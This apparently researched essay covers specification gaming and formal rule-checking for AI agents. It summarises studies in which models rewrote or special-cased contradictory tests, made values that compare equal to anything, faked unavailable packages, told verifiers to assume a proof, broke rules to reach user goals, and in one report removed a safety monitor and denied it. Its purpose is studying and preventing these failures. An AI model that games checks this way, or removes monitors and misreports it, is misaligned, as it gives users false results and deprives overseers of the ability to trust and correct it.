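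Benchmark scores can lose their meaning in the same way. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

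Krakovna and colleagues explicitly link specification gaming to assumptions, and Dharna and colleagues attribute part of it to constraints that designers left implicit. The division into these three cases and the comparison with realizability that follows are interpretations, not claims by either group.

### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench makes the second kind of failure measurable. Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. They used 103 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. Each task has two versions. If the description implies that a function `f` should turn 2 into 4, the tests might demand:

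```
one wrong test:        f(2) = 5
contradictory tests:   f(2) = 4   and   f(2) = 5
```

Models had instructions to follow the description, to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to change the tests. Any model that passes has therefore cheated, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

In synthesis terms, the description and the tests together form an unsatisfiable specification, because no function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input. This is worse than an unrealizable specification like the bus arbiter's, which the arbiter still fulfils if the bus happens to be open. Adding an assumption can make the arbiter's specification realizable, but no consistent assumption can remove a contradiction between requirements, so someone has to give up one of them.

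The models still passed, because the two tests contradict each other only under the unwritten conventions that make them meaningful: that the tests stay unchanged, that a function returns the same output for the same input, and that values compare as equal only when they are equal. Besides rewriting tests, models wrote functions that counted how often a test had called them and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any piece of text.

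On tasks from real software projects with one wrong test, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the puzzles with one wrong test, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, while the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%.

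Zhong and colleagues also tested a way for models to stop without cheating. In the main experiment, the prompt told models to stop if they found a flawed test, but the run then continued for a fixed number of turns, with a report of which tests had failed. In the new version, a model could submit a set phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run immediately. On the software projects with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

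Giving a model the option to report a conflict repairs the specification by changing "finish the task" to "finish the task or report the conflict", which a model can always do. That may explain why the option worked so well for two of the models, but it can't explain why the third, which had the same option, used it less.

### Agents with infeasible goals in 2026

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect when they allowed models to skip or abandon the task in three settings where it was impossible: the empty-file setting and two sets of programming puzzles with an incorrect test. With the empty file, gaming fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, which gamed the check in 7% of runs. The option was less effective on the puzzles. Averaged over the three settings, gaming fell sharply for the models from OpenAI and xAI, and stayed level or rose slightly for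 the others.

Newer models seem to cheat less on such tasks, though the figures are hard to compare. *Reward Hacking*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that model cheated on impossible programming problems at a rate of 37.5%, or 20% with a prompt against hacking. It gives rates of 45% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested three newer models on seven of the ImpossibleBench tasks: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhang varied the wording, the tools and what the models were told about other agents. The models changed a protected test in only 3 of 202 valid runs, each time after a forged message claimed that somebody had authorized the change. This low rate is encouraging, but Zhang's main measure counts only changes to the tests, whereas ImpossibleBench also counts programs that special-case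 the tests and other tricks. Wording affected what the models did instead of changing tests. Claude Fable 5.1, which never changed a test, reported the conflict to a human in all 53 runs with Zhang's own strict instructions, but in only 6 of 28 runs with wording taken from ImpossibleBench, where it usually stopped without reporting anything.

The tasks in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) are closer to the unrealizable arbiter. The agents had to set up software so that its tests would run, but the software needed a package that they could not legitimately obtain. In one case, the package was on a server that only a company's own staff could reach. If the server had delivered the package, an honest setup would have succeeded. The task thus relied on the false assumption that the environment makes every required package available.

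Matter counted a run as fabricated if the tests passed, because that could happen only if the agent had written a fake package or changed the tests. SetupX, a setup agent running Qwen3.5 Plus, fabricated all 16 runs that had no rule against this. A rule in the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. Putting the same rule in the project's documentation made little difference (21 of 24), partly because many agents never opened the file.

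Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fabricated anything in the 16 runs with this agent. The fix was harder to apply to two existing tools, SetupX and Repo2Run. Both needed a dedicated command for reporting problems, and Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

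AI agents at work usually have to follow several sets of instructions at once. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) points out that designers typically write an agent's constraints separately and assume they are "jointly satisfiable". It calls constraints irreconcilable at a given turn if no response satisfies them all, which applies the formal notion of unsatisfiability to a single reply.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 open models on 97 office tasks of this sort, set in seven invented organisations. A typical task is to send a payment that needs two signatures when one is still missing. Nobody with the authority to sign is available until the task is over, so the agent can either comply with the rule and fall short of the goal, or break the rule and finish. Lee and colleagues put the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document.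 They also ran each task with and without "persistence", meaning instructions to keep going until the work is done and up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. On average, the models broke the rule in this share of runs:

| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

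The averages conceal a wide spread. For rules in documents, with persistence, the rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The agents in the bottom row had almost always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The most common justification was the user's goal. These agents had the relevant information but gave the goal priority over the rule.

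*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether 12 models would violate ethical, legal or safety constraints under pressure to meet performance targets. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models had rates of 25% or more. When asked afterwards, models often judged their own actions unethical. Adding another fact about the environment to the specification would not have helped in these cases, because the models could already identify what was wrong with their actions.

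**Learned tendencies.** A loophole is a property of the specification, but how often a model uses it depends on the model. A synthesis program has all the moves and rules of the game it searches, and its verdict depends on the meaning of the formulas, so a guarantee has the same force wherever it appears in the specification. But for the models in Unfinished-Bench, without persistence, moving a rule from the instruction to a document multiplied violations almost sevenfold. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found an effect of training. They compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the trained model gamed the same tasks more, by 32% to 170%.

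The game itself is also unknown. An engineer can list every move and position in the robot's maze, but nobody who wrote a software test listed "redefine what equality means" among the programmer's moves. A well-separation check on the formulas would have missed that move, just as it misses a gripper that the formulas don't describe.

The loophole in synthesis exists because the specification is a plain implication from assumptions to guarantees, which a system can satisfy by breaking an assumption. Rewards rarely have that form. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) follows a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, which defines reward hacking in terms of two rewards, the proxy the agent receives and the true objective the designer has in mind. Under this definition, an agent gains nothing by breaking an assumption unless doing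 so happens to raise the proxy.

The same logic applies almost literally to program verification. Program verifiers accept a program if they can prove it correct, and they let the programmer mark statements as assumptions that need no proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a function that should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Instead of proving that it does, a language model added a line telling the verifier to assume so, and the verifier accepted the program. The model had assumed the specification itself, which is the trivial repair Brenguier warns about. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) screens for an even blunter version, `assume(false)`, a contradiction from which a verifier can derive anything. These cheats are easy to catch because they appear in the program text, so a checker need only compare the assumptions before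 and after the model's work.

A verifier can reward the wrong behavior even when the proof contains no false assumption. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained on a verifier's verdicts. Some tasks included helper functions that already contained the answer, and the model learned to call them. Its programs met their formal specifications, but it had not learned to write the intended algorithms.

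CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players also score points by hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues quote the developers of an AI agent for the game, who had assumed that an agent with a good score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, repeatedly catching fire. On average, it scored 20% more than human players.

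One could call "a high score requires finishing the race" a missing domain assumption. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flawed reward, but they also say that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon. They acknowledge that the boundary between flawed rewards and poorly constrained environments is fuzzy.

Any mismatch between a score and its purpose can be restated as a false belief that the two agree, which makes every case of gaming a failed assumption by definition. A more useful test is whether changing the environment could make the assumption true. In CoastRunners, moving three targets might have been enough. In the dungeon game NetHack, by contrast, players score points for killing monsters, and many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels to do that instead of pursuing the game's real goal. Fixing this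 without redesigning the game requires a different reward.

Some gaming also happens when the task is feasible. In another setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service model must give every customer a link for rating its performance, which it can easily do. They measured how much more often models left out the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones.

### What a realizability test would have caught

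The payment task from Unfinished-Bench fits into two guarantees, if `approved` means that both signatures are there:

```
F paid                        (the payment goes out at some point)
G (¬approved → ¬paid)         (it never goes out without both signatures)
```

With the names changed, this is the bus arbiter's specification, and it is unrealizable for the same reason. The counter-strategy is a signatory who never signs. A mining program would propose `F approved`, the assumption that both signatures will be there at some point, and an office manager could say at once that people go on holiday. The better repair changes the guarantee:

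```
F (paid ∨ reported)           (the agent pays or reports the problem)
G (approved → ¬reported)      (it does not report a problem if it could pay)
```

Together with the signature rule, this is realizable without any assumption, because the agent can look up the signatures before it acts. Without the last formula, an agent that always reported a problem straight away would count as correct.

The other cases would have fared differently, depending on what the specification said:

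| What the specification demands | Result of the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the description and pass tests that contradict it | Fails | No program does both |
| Make the tests pass | Passes | A fake package is enough |
| Make the tests pass with the real package | Fails | The server may refuse to deliver it |
| Reach a high score in CoastRunners | Passes | Circling in the lagoon is enough |

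For the first row, even a plain satisfiability check would be enough. The two middle rows describe the same task from Matter's experiments. The agents' prompts stressed passing tests, and a test of that goal alone would have found no problem. As with the mine pump and its drainage assumption, the test exposes the missing package only after somebody has written down why the package matters. That step would often be the hard part. In Unfinished-Bench, for example, the rule is in one section of one of 471 internal documents.

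The test could not have exposed the problems with the claw, the boat or the customer service model beforehand, because each task has a solution and the failure comes from which one training tends to produce. If OpenAI had included isolation in its evaluation's specification, the test could have shown that something depended on it, but not that the agents were actually isolated.

The realizability test also does not show whether a model will obey the specification. A specification that includes a way to stop and report is realizable and passes the test, but Claude Opus 4.1 had that option in ImpossibleBench and still cheated far more often than GPT-5 did with the same option.

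## What objectives and instructions leave unsaid

An agent can defeat the purpose of its instructions without trying to. A garden robot whose instructions mention only paths and lawns may drive through a newly planted flower bed because the person who wrote them never pictured one. Unlike the models that rewrote their tests, the robot isn't exploiting anything. A realizability test would not reveal the omission, because an objective that leaves out flower beds is easy to meet.

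### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to work out which parts of its objective it should not trust. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function scores those. The robot then meets lava, which the reward function does not penalize, and if it follows the function literally, it drives straight in.

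The proposal is to treat the reward that Alice wrote, the proxy, as evidence about the true reward she has in mind. She chose the proxy because it led to good behaviour in the environments she was thinking of. It therefore tells the robot a good deal about grass and nothing about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour is, by the true reward, in the training environment. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

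```
P(proxy | w, M)  ∝  exp( β · w·f(proxy) )
P(w | proxy, M)  ∝  P(w) · exp( β · w·f(proxy) ) / Z(w)

w         =  a candidate true reward, with one weight per feature
             (such as the number of grass cells crossed)
M         =  the training environment
f(proxy)  =  the average amount of each feature that a robot
             collects in M when it pursues the proxy
β         =  how reliably the designer picks a good proxy
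P(w)      =  the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy
Z(w)      =  the total of exp( β · w·f(p) ) over every proxy p
             that the designer could have written
```

In an invented example, the robot can reach the target in the training environment by crossing either four cells of grass or six of dirt. The penalty per cell is 1 for dirt, and the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the penalty for grass is 1 or 3. Alice could have written "be quick", which leads across the grass, or "avoid grass", and she wrote the second. If the grass penalty is 3, the total is 12 for the grass route and 6 for the dirt route, and with β = 1 Alice would write "avoid grass" with probability 99.8%. If the grass penalty is 1, the totals are 4 and 6, and the probability is only 12%. Her choice therefore makes the robot 89% confident that the grass penalty is 3.

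The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of f is zero whichever proxy Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of the calculation. Unless the robot already linked lava to grass, its beliefs about lava don't change.

A robot can be uncertain about the reward for lava and still drive into it. If a lava cell is as likely to be worth +10 as −10, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximizes average reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case. It samples possible true reward functions and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them, which leads around the lava. They found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust, because then no single sampled reward function has to penalize every dangerous terrain.

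They tested this on small grid maps, with no lava in training and lava on 5% of the test cells. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate signal for each terrain. They also tried two sensors whose readings always matched in training but differed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The robot headed for a target that both sensors registered as a target. In the hardest version, the robot had no lava signal at all, only 50 raw measurements per cell. It did about as well as before if Alice's reward depended directly on those measurements. If she had first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

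Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Their method also relies on rewards that are simple weighted sums and on a single model of how designers make mistakes. The robot also has to know which environments Alice had in mind. If she had thought about lava and judged it harmless, she might have written the same reward function, and the robot would make pointless detours.

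Two follow-ups appeared in 2018. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines the proxies into one distribution over true rewards, so the designer doesn't have to find one proxy that works in all of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* keeps the same assumption about designers, and notes that the true reward need not belong to the family from which the designer picks proxies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same basic picture, with a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly and an agent that optimizes an approximation of them.

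### Probability compared with logic

Inverse reward design and assumption mining both recover something an author took for granted. This comparison is an interpretation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not make it. In temporal logic, Alice's hidden assumption is `G ¬lava`, which means that the robot never meets lava.

Assumption mining would not have found this assumption, because mining starts from a failed realizability test, and a robot can reach its target quickly whether or not there is lava on the way. Alice would first have had to write a guarantee about lava, just as somebody had to write a guarantee about the water before the pump's drainage assumption could be found. Inverse reward design doesn't need a failed test because it uses the environments the author had in mind, which a specification normally leaves out. The nearest equivalent in mining is the set of example traces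 a user may supply.

Mining produces a written assumption, such as "the robot never meets lava", that Alice could immediately judge true or false. With inverse reward design, the robot takes a detour based on a probability distribution over reward functions, and Alice may never find out why.

Both methods are also limited by their inputs. A mining program can only combine the signals in the specification, and Alice's robot can be wary of lava only if at least one sensor reads it differently from dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected further progress to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

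### Agents that guess instead of asking

Language models know far more about the world than Alice's robot, so they can often guess what an instruction leaves out, and they can also ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models ask, using 500 reports of real software faults. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary, without details such as error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered questions using only the full report.

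When the prompt did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave each model either the full report or the summary, without indicating which, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions:

| Model | Failed to ask about a summary (mild → strong encouragement) | Asked about a full report (mild → strong encouragement) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
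| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two apart on both counts. Llama learned to ask about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked.

When the prompt required them to ask questions, models fixed up to 74% more faults than they did from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, but Llama reached only 54%. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they could not find, usually in about four questions. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about code details that a user would not know. A question about an unstated assumption is useful only if somebody can answer it, and that applies to mined formulas too.

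Qwen also filled gaps by guessing from its own knowledge, and it was right often enough to raise its score. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect, however, that some models had seen these public bug reports in training. Such guesses would presumably be less accurate on a company's private code.

The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one, and the summaries had less detail than most vague reports people write. These models are also well out of date as of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models ask. The gap between the two columns is a more durable result. It shows that a prompt can make a model ask more often without teaching it when to ask.

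OpenAI has since addressed this in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the October 2026 version, models should seek clarification where they need it, check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection, and treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The last instruction explicitly forbids models to make an assumption about their environment.

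### Rules inferred from bare warnings

An agent with nobody to ask may still get a signal that something went wrong. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests how much a language model agent can learn from warnings that give no reason. The agent sees a reward but not the designer's true objective, and after each episode it is told only which of its steps were dangerous. Every few episodes, it reviews the record and rewrites a short list of plain-English rules, which it follows in the next round. Its weights never change, so everything it learns is in the list.

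Gallego used five small grid worlds and five office or software tasks with the same structure, such as migrating a database. With both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the warnings had usually stopped by the third round, after 9 to 15 episodes. Three of the grid worlds show what kind of rule came out:

| What the designer objects to | Rule that the agent wrote |
|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it | Entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous, and from the west it is safe |
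| Pressing a button that disables the agent's off switch | Cell B is a dangerous hazard |
| Crossing a forbidden tile, whether or not a supervisor is watching | Never step on C cells |

A person can read, check and correct such rules, which is an advantage over knowledge stored in a network's weights. Gallego is too generous, though, in also crediting them with correct reasoning. Nothing about cell B is hazardous to the agent, and an auditor who read the second rule would not learn that it concerns the off switch. The rule about the box has a hidden environment assumption, because it is right only for this arrangement of walls. On another map, a push from the west might trap the box instead. The agent's first version of the rule mentioned that the push from the north leaves the box in a dangerous position, but its second version kept only the compass directions.

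The absence of a warning can also be misleading. In the supervisor task, the warning appears only when the true objective penalizes a step more than the visible reward does. If the supervisor is present, both already include the penalty, so crossing the tile triggers no warning. Claude's median true score on this task was 25 out of 41, with a median of zero warnings. An agent would get the same result if it crossed the tile in two of three episodes, both times in front of the supervisor.

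For comparison, Gallego let the agent reflect on its visible reward alone, and argues that this makes agents less safe. In the clearest case, a boat race, Claude first went round the track the right way but was going the wrong way two rounds later. Its true score fell from 20 to −10, but its visible score also fell, from 10 to −5, so it is odd to call this reward hacking. In three of the other nine tasks, both models found the safe behaviour by reflecting on reward alone. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the feedback in this condition read "No safety warnings" even after dangerous episodes.

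False alarms did less damage than one might expect. When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the true score fell by 15% on average, though by 59% in the supervisor task. Gallego did not test missed warnings but suspects they are worse. The agent can only write rules about dangers that it has already run into and that a person or monitor has recognised, which is too late when the danger is lava.

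### Looking for conflicts in written guidelines

Companies also write behaviour guidelines for their models, and these can contradict themselves in situations that nobody foresaw. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such situations systematically. They took pairs of values, such as following a task and giving sound business advice, and had language models write requests that brought the two into conflict. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

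Zhang and colleagues expected models to disagree most where the guidelines were unclear. To test this, they had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec of the time. Where the five disagreed most, all of them failed in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. In some of these cases, the Spec contradicted itself. It told models to assume the best intentions but also restricted risky information. If a request had a legitimate research use and some potential for harm, a model would violate one of these principles whether it answered or refused.

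This resembles a realizability check. A request with no acceptable reply is like high water and methane arriving together at the mine pump, since every possible response breaks a rule. Both methods search for such cases before they occur in use, but people must still decide which rule to relax.

The formal check is better in most respects. It covers every possible reply, whereas five failures show only that five models did not find a good one. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The Spec said no topic was off limits, and gave a similar example about a tobacco company in which the model should simply comply. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between factual accuracy and presenting every viewpoint, but perhaps an acceptable essay was possible and the models were too cautious.

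A formal check also gives a definite answer, whereas any two of the stress test's three judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. If one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. And a search that finds no conflict doesn't rule out conflicts in requests it did not try. But unlike the formal check, the stress test can work on ordinary English with terms like "an objective point of view", which nobody has managed to turn into a formula.

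Conflicts like these also make compliance scores harder to interpret. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. If two principles conflict in some of the test cases, even a model that followed the principles as well as possible would score below 100.

### Rules and reasons

Developers can respond to gaps and conflicts by writing more rules, or by explaining the rules so that a model can work out what to do in cases the rules don't cover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes this as a choice between clear rules and good judgment, and mostly favours judgment. The company's earlier constitution was a list of principles, according to the news site The Decoder, and the new one keeps rigid rules only for a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic tries to explain its reasoning even for those.

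OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, though not as far. In October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgment in situations that "instructions don’t explicitly address". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is still essentially a set of rules for action, and that its contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown.

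The best argument for giving reasons is that a reason states what the rule assumes. A technician who knew why the zoo turnstile had 760 milliseconds to lock could see a worn damper and realise that the rule no longer worked. A model that knows why a rule exists could likewise notice that the reason no longer holds, or that it applies to a case the rule does not mention. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. A commentary on Lawfare adds the legal point that a company could argue that training for judgment is the most reasonable way to prevent harm, since no rulebook can anticipate every danger. Mowshowitz's earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, went further and expected a purely rule-based approach to fail as models become more capable.

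The best argument for fixed rules is that other people can check whether an agent followed them. Constantin reports that, shortly before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An auditor can tell from a log that an agent broke a rule against removing monitors, whatever the agent believed or later claimed. To show that the agent used poor judgment, the auditor would have to reconstruct what it knew and how it weighed its options, and the three judges in the stress test could not agree even on finished answers. Explaining the reason for a rule also gives an agent more room to argue for breaking it. If an agent may set a rule aside when the reason no longer applies, it may also do so when it is wrong about the reason. In Unfinished-Bench, agents wrote down the rule, cited the user's goal and broke the rule anyway.

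In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails in cases people did not anticipate, but also that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. OpenAI says the model should raise the issue with the person and let them decide.

The same division would suit environment assumptions. A rule could stay in force until a person changes it, while the model uses the written reason to know what to watch for and report. This keeps the rule easy to audit and makes a false premise visible, but it works only if there is time to wait for an answer, which the crew at Warsaw did not have.

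## Writing constraints for AI agents that an auditor can check

A fixed rule for an AI agent needs something other than the agent to enforce it. Language models act on the outside world through tools, such as commands that send an email or delete a file, and an ordinary program carries out each call. Developers can therefore add a check that compares each proposed call with written rules and allows or blocks it before it runs. An auditor can compare the same rules with a log of the calls.

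*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 38 studies published since 2022. Fifteen were mainly about verifying agents' plans, ten about enforcing rules and eight about writing them. One study fell into two of these groups, and six gave general background. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, with 13 studies. The evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest of four ratings, usually because only one study in a narrow domain supported the claim. When they repeated the search in September 2026, they also found 11 papers missing from the original 38 that all three screeners would have included.

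The ten open problems they list include translating requirements into logic and checking plans with hundreds of actions, but not testing whether a set of rules is realizable.

### Blocking a tool call

The rules in Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025) have three working parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. Their example covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
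trigger   Transfer
check     !is_to_family_member
enforce   user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not (`!`), it pauses and asks the user. It could instead stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model re-examine its plan.

With handwritten rules, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code runs. In a simulated household, it reduced completed hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The code results also depended on careful human inspection, because the rules flagged 333 programs and the researchers, acting as the user, examined them and let 58 harmless ones run.

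Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has been available to customers of AWS's agent platform since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The platform blocks every tool call unless a `permit` rule allows it, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar leaves out loops and stored state so that a program can analyse the rules mathematically. The analysis finds rules that can never allow anything, rules that allow everything, and rules that conflict. For example, if one rule allows refunds under $100 to gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers, the first rule has no effect.

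Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, measured how much of a written policy can be covered by rules in the policy language Cedar. They used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent into Cedar, added technical constraints from an existing set of tools, and replayed recorded runs against the resulting rules. Depending on the test condition, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

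That shows broad coverage, but most of these runs were ordinary tasks. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent attempted a change. Two rules fired most often, 416 times each, and one of them requires confirmation before any change. A replay can't show whether the agent would have asked for confirmation or whether anybody would have been there to give it. The rules don't specify whether anyone at the hospital is available to confirm changes. If nobody is, the policy might make the agent safe but not useful.

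Because Cedar has no memory, it can't check by itself whether one action came before another. FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues' *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), keeps a graph of past messages and tool calls, and of which ones may have influenced which. Its rules are in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One of them blocks a protected call that lacks approval:

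```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for their guarantee. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives must accurately describe what happened. Both are environment assumptions, but they apply to the whole enforcement system rather than any particular rule.

### What blocking does to the task

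Preventing a bad action doesn't make the task possible. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions by two small open models. In most settings, the models still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the models tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication.

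FORGE, which also gives the agent the reason for blocking an action, did better in a similar test with more capable models. Average success on airline customer service tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. On AgentDojo, a test with hostile instructions hidden in the material that agents read, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The effect of blocking on task success clearly varies with the model, the rules and the task, but too few studies exist to separate these factors.

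### Testing agents against temporal rules

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use temporal logic to evaluate household agents, without blocking anything. Their rules include conditions that must always hold, responses that must follow an event, and responses with a time limit. Two examples concern an oven:

```
G (OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper))
G (OvenOn → F OvenOff)
```

The evaluation checks in three stages whether a model can translate an English rule into the right formula, whether the model's plan obeys the formulas, and whether the formulas still hold when a simulator carries out the actions. For the last stage, Zhan and colleagues sample five runs per task and combine them into a tree of possible outcomes.

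When the prompt gave the rules as formulas, 91.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's plans were safe, but only 5.7% of its simulated runs were. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 96.5% and 15.4%. The two stages used different tasks, and the simulated ones emphasised physical hazards, so the drop doesn't measure execution alone. But plans also leave out details that affect safety. A plan that includes turning the oven off satisfies the second formula, but the first depends on where the agent puts the kitchen paper, which the plan may not show. In one simulated run, a lit candle ended up close to toilet paper.

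Zhan and colleagues note that the simulator's level of detail limits which rules they can check. Their tree also contains only the outcomes they sampled, so a clean result doesn't cover every way the agent might act.

| System | Are environment assumptions stated? | What can be checked before use? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No, the rules have no place for them | Not realizability |
| SENTINEL | Not with the rules; the simulator builds them in | Whether two formulas mean the same, and whether a plan obeys them |
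| Cedar on AWS's platform | Not in the rules | Contradictions, conflicts and rules that are too permissive |
| FORGE | Yes, two for the whole system | Contradictions, redundant rules and the conditions for blocking an action |

The lack of a realizability test is understandable, since an agent can always obey pure prohibitions by doing nothing. A specification can be unrealizable only if it also states what the agent must achieve.

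### A deletion rule, worked through

Suppose a company's agent deletes files on request, but needs approval. Its inputs are `req` (a request) and `ok` (an approval), and its output is `del` (a deletion). At each step, the agent sees `ok` before it acts.

```
Rule 1:   G (del → ok)         (it deletes only when approval is present)
Rule 2:   G (req → F del)      (every request is eventually carried out)
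```

This is a constructed example, but Rule 1 has the same purpose as FORGE's approval rule. Each rule is realizable by itself. An agent that never deletes anything obeys Rule 1, and one that deletes at every step obeys Rule 2. The two rules together are satisfiable, since a request and an approval might arrive at the same step. But they are not realizable together, for the same reason as in the bus arbiter example. The environment can send a request at step 0 and then withhold approval forever.

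The missing assumption follows from that counter-strategy:

1. The environment wins if, at some point, a request arrives and approval is absent from then on. As a formula, this is `F (req ∧ G ¬ok)`.
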